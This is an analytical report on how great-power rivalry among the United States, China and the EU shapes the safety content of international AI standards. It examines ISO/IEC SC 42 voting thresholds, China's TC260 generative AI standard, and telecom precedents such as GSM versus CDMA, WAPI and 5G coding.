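# How great-power rivalry shapes the safety content of international AI standards

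## How AI standards are made and what counts as safety content

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or guidance for doing something the same way each time. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers and how phones connect to Wi-Fi routers. Since 2018 an international committee has worked on standards for artificial intelligence (AI), including how to describe an AI system, manage its risks and audit the company that builds it. Experts from the United States, China and European Union (EU) countries sit on that committee while their governments compete for the lead in AI.

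China (2021), the EU (2022) and the United States (2023) have all published strategies that treat standards as a national asset (Kerry 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*). This report examines how their rivalry affects the safety content of standards, meaning whatever a standard says about preventing harm from AI. The effect matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and for frontier risk. Frontier risk is large-scale harm from these models, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the system.

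### Where a voluntary document gets its force

The European Union's (2024) regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", so a company that ignores one breaks no law. Many standards get their weight from outside the document, in several ways.

One is legislation. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *European standards*, from the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, explains that manufacturers can comply in other ways but must then prove that their products meet the requirements. For most firms, that burden is reason enough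 to use the standard. American agencies get a similar effect by writing a standard into a regulation by reference. Kerry cites the Energy Department, which did this in 2023 with a test method for industrial pumps.

Purchasing can also make standards binding. The US government's OMB Circular A-119 tells federal agencies to use privately developed consensus standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, so suppliers who want the government's business have to meet them. Private contracts can do the same on a smaller scale. If a hospital's contract for a diagnostic system requires the supplier to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, losing the certificate breaches the contract.

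Trade law gives governments a more general reason to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to base their technical regulations (mandatory product rules) on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. So a government may have to base its own regulations on a standard it opposed in committee.

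The treaty has wide exceptions, though. National security and human safety both count as legitimate aims, and the treaty does not cover what governments buy for their own use. Kerry also notes that it covers products, not services, although many countries follow its approach more broadly. A chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service than a product, so the treaty probably constrains frontier AI less than it constrains cars or medical devices.

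### The bodies and their members

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two largest standards organisations, and their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Their joint committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, counted 51 participating members (P-members) in November 2025, each with one vote, and 26 observers. The United States, China and Russia all take part.

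ISO lists the American national body as SC 42's secretariat and an American, Wael Diab, as its chair until the end of 2027. Leadership of the working groups, where the drafting happens, is more mixed. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists conveners from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for the five main groups. Members appoint the experts, but ISO's rules have them act in a personal capacity and not as delegates. Governments can therefore choose who takes part without formally controlling what they say. Across ISO and IEC, China is now the most active participant, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). The same study found that China's rise mostly tracks its economic growth and innovation, and that European countries hold more places than their innovation would predict.

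The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states and a standards arm called ITU-T. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose working groups consist of individuals or companies, never countries, so its standards are not formal international standards, however widely firms use them. Only ISO, IEC and ITU issue those.

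At the European level, CEN and CENELEC, two federations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. By Hennessy and Mügge's count, the committee had 40 projects finished or under way in November 2025, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) admits companies, universities and public bodies directly as members, and most of its AI work concerns telecoms and cybersecurity.

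The US national body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit. American experts set US positions for SC 42 through the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, coordinates the government's standards work and publishes guidelines and measurement methods, but private bodies write the consensus standards. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

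The Standardization Administration of China, a state agency, represents China in ISO and IEC. Most Chinese standards on AI safety come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

### Who organises the work

In the United States, companies lead the development of standards. A 1995 statute and Circular A-119 make reliance on private standards the default, with the government acting as a convener and participant. A standard is usually judged by whether the market adopts it. The 2023 strategy, however, reserved a leading federal role where national security is at stake, and Kerry warned at the time that a broad reading of "national security" could erode the whole approach.

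In China, unlike in the United States, the state calls the standards meetings and sets their agenda. Ministries lead in the sectors they administer, and officials bring companies together to do the drafting. *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from SESEC, a European liaison project on Chinese standards, describes a typical meeting. In April 2026 a state standards institute gathered more than 30 senior people from Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other organisations in Beijing to discuss international AI standards, with officials from three government departments present. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a TC260 standard, lists about forty organisations as drafters, including Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

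In the EU, CEN and CENELEC write most of their standards on industry's initiative and around 30 percent at the Commission's request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*. In May 2023 the Commission finalised a request for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. JTC 21 drafts the standards, consultants check them against the law, and the Commission cites those that pass in the Official Journal. If this process fails, the AI Act gives the Commission a limited power to write its own "common specifications". Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had gone further than usual in AI, with its officials taking an active part in working-group discussions.

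JTC 21 can build on international standards because long-standing agreements let CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO and IEC texts with or without changes. About 20 of SC 42's 82 finished and planned standards overlap with JTC 21's programme and could contribute to harmonised standards. Text that American and Chinese experts agree on in SC 42 can therefore gain legal effect in Europe.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

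In English, safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with aviation safety and airport security. Many languages use one word for both, including Chinese, where the word is *anquan* (安全). TC260's drafters used "security" in the English title of their generative AI standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" in its translation because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

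Official Chinese usage broadens the word's meaning further. According to *Security*, from Decoding China, a European guide to Chinese political terms, state security means consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues on this basis that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. A Chinese document whose translated title mentions "AI safety" may therefore contain rules about political speech as well as malfunctioning models.

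Frontier AI risks include both security and safety problems. Someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent is an adversary, which makes the problem one of security, while a model that escapes its developers' control is a safety problem because there may be no attacker. When a government or committee switches from one term to the other, some frontier risks can drop out of scope without anyone deciding to exclude them. Comparing documents by the harms they cover is therefore more reliable than comparing them by title.

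### Five levels of safety content

Two standards may cover the same harm but require very different things. A five-level scale describes the difference. The clauses in the table are invented, and all concern a model that gives users knowledge they could use to make weapons.

| Level | What the document contains | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on this harm | None. The standard deals with bias, privacy and accuracy only. |
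| Named | A mention of the harm, with no duty attached | "Risks of generative models include assistance with making biological or chemical weapons." |
| Process required | A duty to deal with the harm, by a method that the developer chooses | "Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could help a user make such weapons, and shall keep a record of the assessment." |
| Test specified | A method that another tester could repeat | "The developer shall put the 400 questions in Annex C to the model ten times each, and shall report the share of answers that two qualified reviewers score as usable help." |
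| Pass mark set | A result that the model must reach | "That share shall not exceed 0.1 percent. The developer shall not release a model that exceeds it." |

Moving from a process clause to a test clause makes the largest practical difference. Under the process clause, one developer could run a six-month trial with biologists, another could write a one-page memo, and both would comply. The test clause makes their results comparable, but a developer who reports that 30 percent of answers gave usable help still complies. A model can fail only when the standard sets a pass mark. In the invented example, where 4,000 answers are scored, a model fails on the fifth bad one.

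Having a pass mark does not make a standard strict. TC260's generative AI standard requires at least 90 percent of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. Up to one answer in ten may therefore contain such a risk, which might be tolerable for mild insults but would be alarming for weapons recipes. A document can also be at different levels for different harms. For example, it might set a pass mark for offensive content and not mention loss of control.

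The level of a clause also does not determine who has to comply with it. The pass mark in the table would bind nobody in a voluntary standard that no law, buyer or certificate relied on, whereas the weaker process clause would bind every developer in a market if a regulation incorporated it. TC260's standard falls between these cases. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but its introduction ties it to the filing and registration of generative AI services that can shape public opinion, so a company that needs to register has good reason to comply. CSET's editors nevertheless think it unclear how far anyone can enforce the more demanding provisions, given the pace of competition among Chinese developers. Which harms a document names, what it requires about them, and who has to comply are therefore separate questions.

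### Four views of what rivalry does

One view is that rivalry waters standards down (dilution), because experts from competing powers can agree on a single text only by removing whatever one side cannot accept. Another is that rivalry splits standards (fragmentation), with each bloc writing its own for the same matter. A more hopeful view is that competition brings standards sooner, since each power hurries to get its own approach adopted first. The fourth is that immature testing science, the interests of the firms that do the drafting and the slowness of consensus explain most of what standards contain, and that rivalry is a lesser cause.

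More than one of these views can be true at once, but they predict different things. If dilution is occurring, the same powers should write stronger clauses at home than they accept together. Weak clauses everywhere, including in documents that no foreign expert worked on, would support the fourth view. If standards are fragmenting, national texts should reach the higher levels of the scale but use tests or pass marks that do not match. The third view mainly predicts that drafts will appear sooner after a rival acts.

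## The view that rivalry waters down safety requirements

The idea of dilution comes from how bargaining works. Suppose three countries are negotiating a clause about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. One would accept a ban on releasing any model that fails a set test. Another would accept a duty to run the test, but no ban. A third would accept only a duty to write a short assessment of the risk. If all three have to agree, the standard will require only the short assessment, the lowest common denominator, because no country rejects it. Rivalry could weaken the standard further by pushing the countries' positions apart and giving each a reason to refuse whatever the others propose.

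This argument explains weak AI standards only if rivals want different levels of strictness, the procedure lets a minority remove content, and most participants prefer a weak text to none. It doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, which makes it more plausible than explanations that rely on sabotage.

The accounts of rivalry that the United States Studies Centre reviewed are mostly about a different worry, that the Chinese state has captured standards bodies to spread its values. A captured standard could still be very strict, but about the wrong things. The Centre concluded in December 2024 that capture had "yet to become apparent". Its data cover participation and leadership posts, not the content of clauses, so they leave open whether rivalry dilutes safety requirements. The Centre also described the international system as relying on "compromise, consensus and global buy-in", which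 the dilution argument treats as a weakness.

### From proposal to publication

Whether a minority can remove content depends on the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the rulebook for committee work, which ISO/IEC (2026) have just revised. ISO (2026) told its members in a letter that the new edition takes effect on 5 October 2026 and replaces the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO's list of the 20 most significant changes includes no changes to voting thresholds, so the arithmetic below probably applies to SC 42's earlier texts too.

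| Stage | What happens | What the project needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members study a subject that is not yet mature | A formal proposal within 24 months, or ISO and IEC cancel the item |
| Proposal | Members vote for 12 weeks (sometimes 8) on a title, scope and justification | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those in favour must supply experts |
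| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies send comments for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote for six weeks on a final text, with no further technical changes | The same two thresholds as at enquiry |
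| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Nothing further |

Members vote on the text as a whole, and a yes vote cannot be conditional on changes. A country that wants a stronger clause on weapons must either reject the entire document or accept it and send comments. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons, so a government that dislikes a text for political reasons has to find a technical objection. ISO's management board can become involved if the objection does not appear to be technical.

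### Who can block a text

On a ballot with 36 votes, all from P-members, a text needs at least 24 votes in favour (two-thirds) and can have no more than nine against (a quarter). If 26 members support the text and 10 oppose it, it fails despite having two votes more than the two-thirds rule requires. When only P-members vote, the quarter rule is always harder to meet, so in practice a text needs the support of three-quarters of them, or 27 of 36.

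Observers and other national bodies can change the result because they may vote at enquiry and approval, and their votes count towards the quarter rule but not the two-thirds rule. A vote of 24 to 12 in favour among P-members would fail if nobody else voted. If 12 observers also vote in favour, the 12 negative votes are exactly a quarter of the 48 cast, and the text passes.

If all 51 of SC 42's participating members vote and nobody else does, 13 votes against will block a text. Even together, the United States and China would need 11 other members to block one. Blocking was easier in December 2020, when ISO listed 31 participating members and eight votes would have been enough.

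European members come closest to a blocking group. When SC 42 had about 40 P-members, 16 of them were EU countries. If those 16 still belong and vote together, they can stop a text that the other 35 members support. But if all 26 observers also voted in favour, the text would pass, because the 16 would cast only 21 percent of the 77 votes. No ISO or IEC rule requires EU countries to vote together, and each national body decides for itself.

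Under these ISO/IEC thresholds, a safety clause can pass over the objections of 12 of the 51 members, but not 13. The thirteenth least demanding member therefore sets the "lowest common denominator". If every member had a veto, the least demanding member would set it. Washington or Beijing could hold a text down only if at least 12 other members also objected.

Tripathi (2025), in *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis at Central European University, cites research on how China lobbied developing countries for votes at the ITU and sometimes tied the request to technology deals under its Belt and Road investment programme. Governments vote directly at the ITU, but not in SC 42. In SC 42, Beijing controls its own vote more directly than Washington does, since ANSI, which casts the US vote, is private.

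The quarter rule lets 13 members block a text they consider too weak as easily as one they consider too strict. Countries that already have a binding AI law are the group most likely to reach that number, so formal voting gives the EU some protection against a very weak text. A blocking minority can only stop a text, so European members cannot use it to add a strong clause.

### How content can disappear without a vote

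Most drafting takes place before any of these ballots, when an objector may not need 12 allies. The rules define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. When someone declares such opposition, the group's leaders decide whether it comes from an important enough part of those interests. If it does not, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead if they fail. ISO/IEC say sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objector can appeal.

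In SC 42 the American chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. The working group on trustworthiness, which handles much of the safety material, had an Irish convener in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Neither a Chinese nor an American expert therefore has a formal way to delete a clause against the judgement of the chair and convener, although an American makes the final call at committee stage.

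Informally, objectors have more influence. The leaders must answer every comment and make every attempt to resolve negative votes. Any two P-members can force a discussion at a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward. Meetings take time, and under the new rules ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for a full standard. A working group with a disputed clause and a few months left may drop the clause to save the rest. The rules partly protect test methods, because time laboratories spend comparing results does not count towards the limit.

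A project's scope can also limit its safety content. Once members have approved a project, widening its scope takes consensus and then a two-thirds vote, so 18 of 51 voting members can keep an extra harm out of the document. Leaving a harm out at the start takes no vote, because the proposer writes the scope. Proposers also need two-thirds support, which gives them a reason to leave out anything that might lose them votes. Omissions made this way would leave no trace, since nobody would have to object.

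ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal from October 2024, shows what watered-down requirements might look like. It nominated Qing An of the Chinese company Alibaba as project leader and assigned the work to the trustworthiness group. Its justification lists possible harms from generative AI, one of the first being that malicious users could get knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or malware, without specialised training. It also states that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, lacks controls for the risks of generative AI, and that no ISO standard identifies who should deal with them. The scope, however, covers only "guidance" and mentions no particular harm, so drafters could leave out weapons entirely and stay within it.

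Rivalry is a poor explanation for that gap. The project leader came from a Chinese company, the committee's American secretariat circulated the proposal, and the text still named weapons. The proposal was for guidance rather than requirements before any member had voted or commented. Its drafters may have expected objections to anything stronger, but nothing in the form suggests that. The argument in the form is that making people responsible for risks they cannot control would be inefficient, which is an ordinary concern of companies in a supply chain.

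Changing a verb can weaken a clause as much as narrowing its scope. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. "The developer shall test the model for help with weapons" creates a duty for anyone who claims to follow the standard. With "should", a developer can skip the test, explain why, and still follow the guidance. On the five-level scale, the clause falls from "process required" to "named". The new rules require a two-thirds vote for "significant technical changes" while a group is drafting, but it is unclear whether changing one verb would count.

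Committee members who cannot agree on a strong standard can also publish a weaker type of document that is easier to approve. A technical report can describe a harm but cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. It needs only a simple majority, or 26 of 51 votes. A technical specification may contain requirements and needs a two-thirds majority, but committees use it for subjects still under development or when a draft standard has failed its ballot.

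However, a technical report is sometimes a first step toward requirements. In April 2020, SC 42 approved a project on functional safety, which covers the use of AI in safety-related functions such as controlling equipment. The project produced a technical report. In April 2023, before the report was published, the committee agreed to ballot a second project on the same subject, this time with the word "requirements" in its title. This sequence is consistent with a committee that wanted to understand the methods before requiring them, so it would be a mistake to count this report as evidence of dilution.

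Rivalry might have its clearest effect by leading experts to withhold information. The United States Studies Centre recommended that governments give technical experts clearer instructions on what they may discuss in standards bodies about dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Experts who are unsure of the rules have a good reason to stay quiet. This would matter most for detailed tests of frontier risks, because a test of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons contains knowledge that governments want to keep from rivals. Experts can much more easily contribute a general duty to assess the risk, which reveals none of that knowledge. Some of this difficulty would remain without rivalry, since nobody should publish questions that could guide a terrorist.

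### Do the rivals want different levels of strictness?

The procedure gives determined objectors some room to weaken a clause, but rivalry dilutes it only if the rivals disagree about how strict it should be. Most of the documented disagreement is instead about which harms matter. Tripathi describes a possible split in which the United States, the EU and their allies use standards that require fairness testing, transparency and human oversight, while China and its partners emphasise security, efficiency and state powers, with few limits on the use of personal data.

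Disagreement of this kind does not always weaken a text. If one side cares about fairness and the other about security, and neither objects to the other's clause, the easiest compromise is to include both. Negotiations between people with different priorities therefore often produce long documents. Negotiators drop a protection that one side wants when it would restrict something the other side wants to do. Privacy rules for facial recognition are a plausible example, because a strict clause would constrain a government that relies on surveillance.

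Rival governments seem more likely to agree that AI should not help criminals build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. No government gains from a chatbot that teaches its citizens to make nerve agents, and the Alibaba-led proposal suggests that Chinese participants are willing to raise the subject in an international committee. China's own standard includes a numerical pass mark for generated content, so China does not oppose pass marks in principle. The rivals could still disagree about who should run a test, how much a developer must reveal, and whether a strict rule would slow their own companies more than the other side's. Such disagreements could lead to weaker clauses, and for frontier AI they seem more likely than a dispute about whether the harm matters.

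Experts may also disagree less than their governments. Tripathi cites von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), who found that experts from rival countries were willing to cooperate in transnational standards bodies while their governments were not ready to work together on global ethical standards for AI. ISO's experts act in a personal capacity, so their willingness to cooperate can shape a draft, but national bodies decide the ballot.

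### Is a weak text better than none?

The remaining premise is that members would accept a weak standard rather than have none. This is probably true of countries with few AI experts and no AI standards of their own. Even an international document that requires little gives their companies and regulators something to work from in managing AI risks.

The powers at the centre of the rivalry, by contrast, can write their own standards. If SC 42 produces nothing useful on a subject, the EU can turn to JTC 21 and China to TC260. European members may still want a joint text, since JTC 21 can build on SC 42's work, but they do not have to accept whatever SC 42 offers. A member with its own committee to fall back on has less reason to agree to a weak clause, but also less reason to keep fighting for a strong one. If it saves its effort for its own committee, the international text may end up weak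 while stricter rules appear elsewhere.

Members can also vote for a standard and then ignore it. ISO and IEC let national bodies republish international texts as national standards but do not require it, although trade law pushes governments towards international texts when they regulate. China's 2021 strategy aimed to bring 85 percent of its domestic standards into line with international ones. The United States Studies Centre considered it unclear whether that meant adopting international texts or turning Chinese standards into international ones.

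A country that can ignore a strict clause with little consequence does not need to spend effort removing it, which is one reason to doubt that rivalry waters down safety requirements. But drafters who want companies in both the American and Chinese markets to use their standard may leave out anything that either country would refuse to adopt, even though neither has the votes to block it.

### What the record shows about AI texts

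The best direct evidence on content points weakly against dilution. Tripathi's thesis concluded that coalitions of democracies had put language on fundamental rights into most new AI standards despite competition with China, while proposals favouring state control persisted in surveillance-heavy areas. If rivals routinely removed what they disliked, rights language should have been among the first things removed. But mentioning a right reaches only the "named" level of the scale, and a mention could be what remained after someone deleted a duty. The thesis also covers rights such as privacy and equality, not frontier risk.

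Under SC 42's rules, rivalry between the United States and China could weaken safety requirements, but the evidence here so far contains no case of a safety clause being dropped from a text for that reason. Such a case would be hard to find with either study's sources. Tripathi worked from public documents, without interviews, and noted that many negotiations take place behind closed doors and that official minutes are sparse. The United States Studies Centre built its dataset from annual reports, webpages and institutional data, and it urged standards bodies to publish votes and proposals.

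Enquiry ballot records could settle the question. After every enquiry ballot, the committee's secretariat must prepare a report with the result, the text of each comment and its response to each one, and ISO or IEC sends the report to the national bodies. If a safety clause was deleted after an objection, the report would show which country objected and the technical reason it gave. ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a user account.

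## The view that rivalry splits standards, and the telecom precedents

Rivals weaken a shared standard only if they still want one; otherwise, standards may split. Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that AI standards are already splitting. Zhu describes standard-setting as changing from a search for the best technical solution into a contest between states, and suggests that ISO and IEC may lose influence as Washington and Beijing deal with each other directly.

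There are good reasons to expect a split. The United States, China and the EU each have their own drafting bodies and a market so large that foreign companies will follow local rules to enter it. They also disagree about values. Zhu sees a likely clash with Europe over TC260's generative AI requirements, whose list of risks starts with violating core socialist values. On security, a US agency would hardly trust a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons if a Chinese ministry had written the questions, and Beijing would be just as wary of an American test.

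The SC 42 committee has kept gaining members, which is weak evidence against a split in standards. A country can keep its seat and write its own rules without using the standards the committee agrees on.

### Who gets to choose the shared design

Economists often treat standards as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from using the same standard and the difficulty is agreeing on one. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that this leaves out the fight over which standard to use. Several arrangements may be better than no coordination, and the best of them lie on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Governments may all want to reach the frontier but disagree about which point on it to choose. Krasner found that relative power mostly decided which point they reached.

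His cases come from communications. Before the 1970s, governments divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict, because they mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for all of them. New technologies then changed their interests and relative power, and governments began to fight over their shares of the spectrum. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was very unequal and governments disagreed about basic principles. No international regime formed, and the stronger states did what they liked. Countries without frontier AI developers could be in a similar position if the countries with such developers choose to act alone.

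Daniel Drezner's 2007 book *All Politics Is Global* predicts when governments will agree. He defines great powers as governments that regulate very large markets, which at the time meant the United States and the EU. China now qualifies too. The table is based on the summary in the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) and on Drezner's essay for Cato Unbound (2007).

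| Outcome | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | The great powers agree and few other countries object strongly | Technical management of the internet |
| Club standards | The great powers agree but others resist, so they use a smaller body | Financial codes, through the Financial Stability Forum |
| Rival standards | The great powers disagree and each has a group of allies | Genetically modified crops |
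| Sham standards | The great powers disagree and everyone else's interests diverge widely | International commitments to free expression |

Rival standards are fragmentation. Sham standards are principles that nobody can enforce, which is where dilution leads if it goes far enough.

Drezner attributes disagreement to the cost of adjustment, meaning what a country loses by changing its existing rules. In Cato Unbound he argues that this loss is greatest where the people affected cannot easily move to other work, because they will fight to keep the rules they have. Farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups did so over genetically modified crops. The United States and the EU each promoted their own rules in friendly organisations, neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world divided between them.

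For AI, this leads to different predictions for different harms. Governments already have firm rules on speech and privacy, and Drezner found that they defended such rules even when doing so restricted internet use. Few governments have long-standing rules on testing models for help with weapons, so agreeing on a test would require fewer changes to existing rules. Rivals might therefore be unable to share the whole of a document like TC260's, which covers both political content and other harms, even if they could accept parts of it.

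### When separate standards win

In a simple model, two powers, A and B, each have their own design for the same standard. A power gains 3 if both use its design and 2 if both use the rival's. If each keeps its own, each gains 3 minus c, where c is the loss from separation. That loss might include duplicated work, smaller equipment markets, and products that work on only one side of the border.

| | B uses A's design | B uses B's design |
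|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's design** | A gains 3, B gains 2 | Each gains 3 − c |
| **A uses B's design** | Each gains 2 − c | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

Suppose c is 0.4. If B keeps its own design, A gains 2.6 by keeping its own and 2 by adopting B's. If B adopts A's design, A gains 3 by keeping its own and 1.6 by switching to B's. A therefore keeps its own design whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so the standards split.

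If c is 1.5, separation gives each power only 1.5. Each would rather give way than stand alone but wants the other to give way, which is the contest Krasner described. Powers prefer giving way to separation only when c is above 1, because 1 is the difference between getting one's own design and living with the rival's.

When c is between 0.5 and 1, the powers separate even though a shared design would give them more in total. With c at 0.8, each power gains 2.2, or 4.4 in total, while a shared design would produce 5. A could pay B between 0.2 and 0.8 to adopt A's design, perhaps through patent royalties, and both would gain more than by separating. They could also build half of the standard from each design and gain roughly 2.5 each. Below 0.5 neither bargain works, because the powers gain more in total by staying apart.

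Rivalry can change these numbers. If Washington thinks that relying on a Chinese design is a security risk, the 2 might fall to 1, and standards would split at any c below 2. Trade barriers also make a split more likely by lowering c, since incompatibility does less harm to two powers that sell each other little.

The model would explain nothing if c could be inferred only from the outcome. Telecoms is a fairer test because we can identify who would pay for incompatible phones and networks without knowing the outcome.

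### GSM, CDMA and the transatlantic dispute

In the 1980s most Western European countries had their own analogue mobile networks, and subscribers had trouble using their phones abroad. Europe's postal and telecoms administrations began work on a common digital system in 1982 (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*). On 7 September 1987, network operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy it. The system, GSM, had more than a million users in Europe by the end of 1993.

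When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocated spectrum for digital phones in 1994, it let operators choose their own technology. Four technologies came into use, including GSM and one that the US company Qualcomm promoted, CDMA. The split came less from rivalry than from different ideas about regulation. European governments wanted phones that worked across borders, while the FCC left the choice to the market.

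The split between CDMA and GSM lasted because most callers hardly noticed it. As Gandal and colleagues point out, an American with a CDMA phone could call someone on a GSM network because the networks were connected. Cabral and Salant (2008), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, conclude that the split mainly hurt operators and equipment makers, who lost economies of scale, and travellers whose phones did not work abroad.

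Governments became more involved in third-generation (3G) standards. European manufacturers backed WCDMA, while Qualcomm backed CDMA2000, which was easier for existing CDMA operators to adopt. Gandal and colleagues suggest that Europeans may have preferred WCDMA because it denied CDMA firms a head start. The voting rules at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, helped the European manufacturers. Agreement required 71 percent of votes, which were weighted by members' European turnover, and Qualcomm had no significant revenue in Europe.

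In December 1998 the EU adopted a measure that appeared to force its operators to use the European technology. According to The New York Times, the US secretaries of state and commerce, the trade representative and the head of the Federal Communications Commission sent a joint letter of concern. The European telecoms commissioner, Martin Bangemann, then said that Europe would not bar competing standards. The International Herald Tribune's *The Standards Battle, or Survival by Numbers* (1999) said the disagreement had looked as if it could start a transatlantic trade war.

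The companies settled the patent dispute themselves in March 1999. Qualcomm and the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson licensed their patents to each other, dropped their lawsuits, and agreed to support one world CDMA standard "with three optional modes" (Qualcomm, 1999). Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The Los Angeles Times' *Telecom Chiefs on Same Wavelength* reported relief among manufacturers, carriers and trade officials. In the model's terms, the royalties and the purchase were payments that made a shared standard more attractive to both sides.

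The "single" standard was only partly unified, though, because WCDMA and CDMA2000 phones remained incompatible. Europe formally allowed both, but Cabral and Salant note that national regulators allocated frequencies in ways that made CDMA2000 hard to deploy, and no firm deployed it in Europe's 3G bands. International AI standards could similarly hide a split by listing approved methods and letting each country choose its own.

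The split ended when operators wanted the same fourth-generation (4G) technology. Verizon Wireless, a large CDMA operator, had chosen LTE, as had many GSM operators. Fierce Network judged that these choices had effectively removed the need for Qualcomm's own 4G design. Qualcomm stopped developing that design on 13 November 2008 and backed LTE, according to Engadget's *Qualcomm throws in the towel on UMB* (2008).

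### Chinese proposals, from WAPI to New IP

China's dispute over wireless security is closer to AI safety, because it concerned a security feature rather than the connection itself. In May 2003 China issued its own wireless security standard, WAPI, as an alternative to the security used in Wi-Fi, and planned to make it compulsory for equipment sold in China. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the encryption method through designated Chinese companies, some of them competitors. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote to Beijing to object, and on 21 April China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

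After American trade pressure ended the compulsory rule, China took WAPI to ISO and IEC. In March 2006 their national members rejected it and approved the security design from IEEE, the professional association behind Wi-Fi, as the international standard. Separation had a serious drawback, because a laptop that supported only WAPI could not have joined an ordinary secured Wi-Fi network abroad. WAPI still survived in China. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers built in both.

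Economists call this multi-homing, or using more than one standard at once. Farrell (2011) groups it with converters as one of four ways to make products compatible. The others are letting users choose, negotiating in a standards body, and following a leader. Both multi-homing and converters reduce c, which makes separate standards easier to tolerate.

TD-SCDMA, which the Chinese company Datang developed with Germany's Siemens, lasted longer. The ITU accepted it as a 3G technology in May 2000, along with WCDMA and CDMA2000. China did not license 3G networks until January 2009, more than seven years after the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo launched WCDMA. The government then gave TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and the two foreign technologies to its competitors.

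Hardly any operator abroad used TD-SCDMA. China could sustain it because its home market was enormous, but Chinese customers waited years for 3G. As with CDMA, the split ended with the next generation. China backed TD-LTE, a version of LTE within the common 4G standard, and licensed it in December 2013. Having its own 3G technology may have helped China shape TD-LTE.

In 2016 engineers argued over how fifth-generation (5G) phones should correct transmission errors. Qualcomm and several other companies favoured a method called LDPC, while Huawei and many Chinese companies favoured polar codes. At meetings that October and November, the members of 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from the United States, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and India, chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for those that carry control signals.

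Both sides could get a method into the standard because it had two places to fill. The methods also suited different jobs, since LDPC handles large blocks of data at high speed and polar codes work well on short messages. All 5G phones use both. Huawei and Qualcomm had strong reasons to agree on a single 5G standard, because they would have lost customers around the world if it had split.

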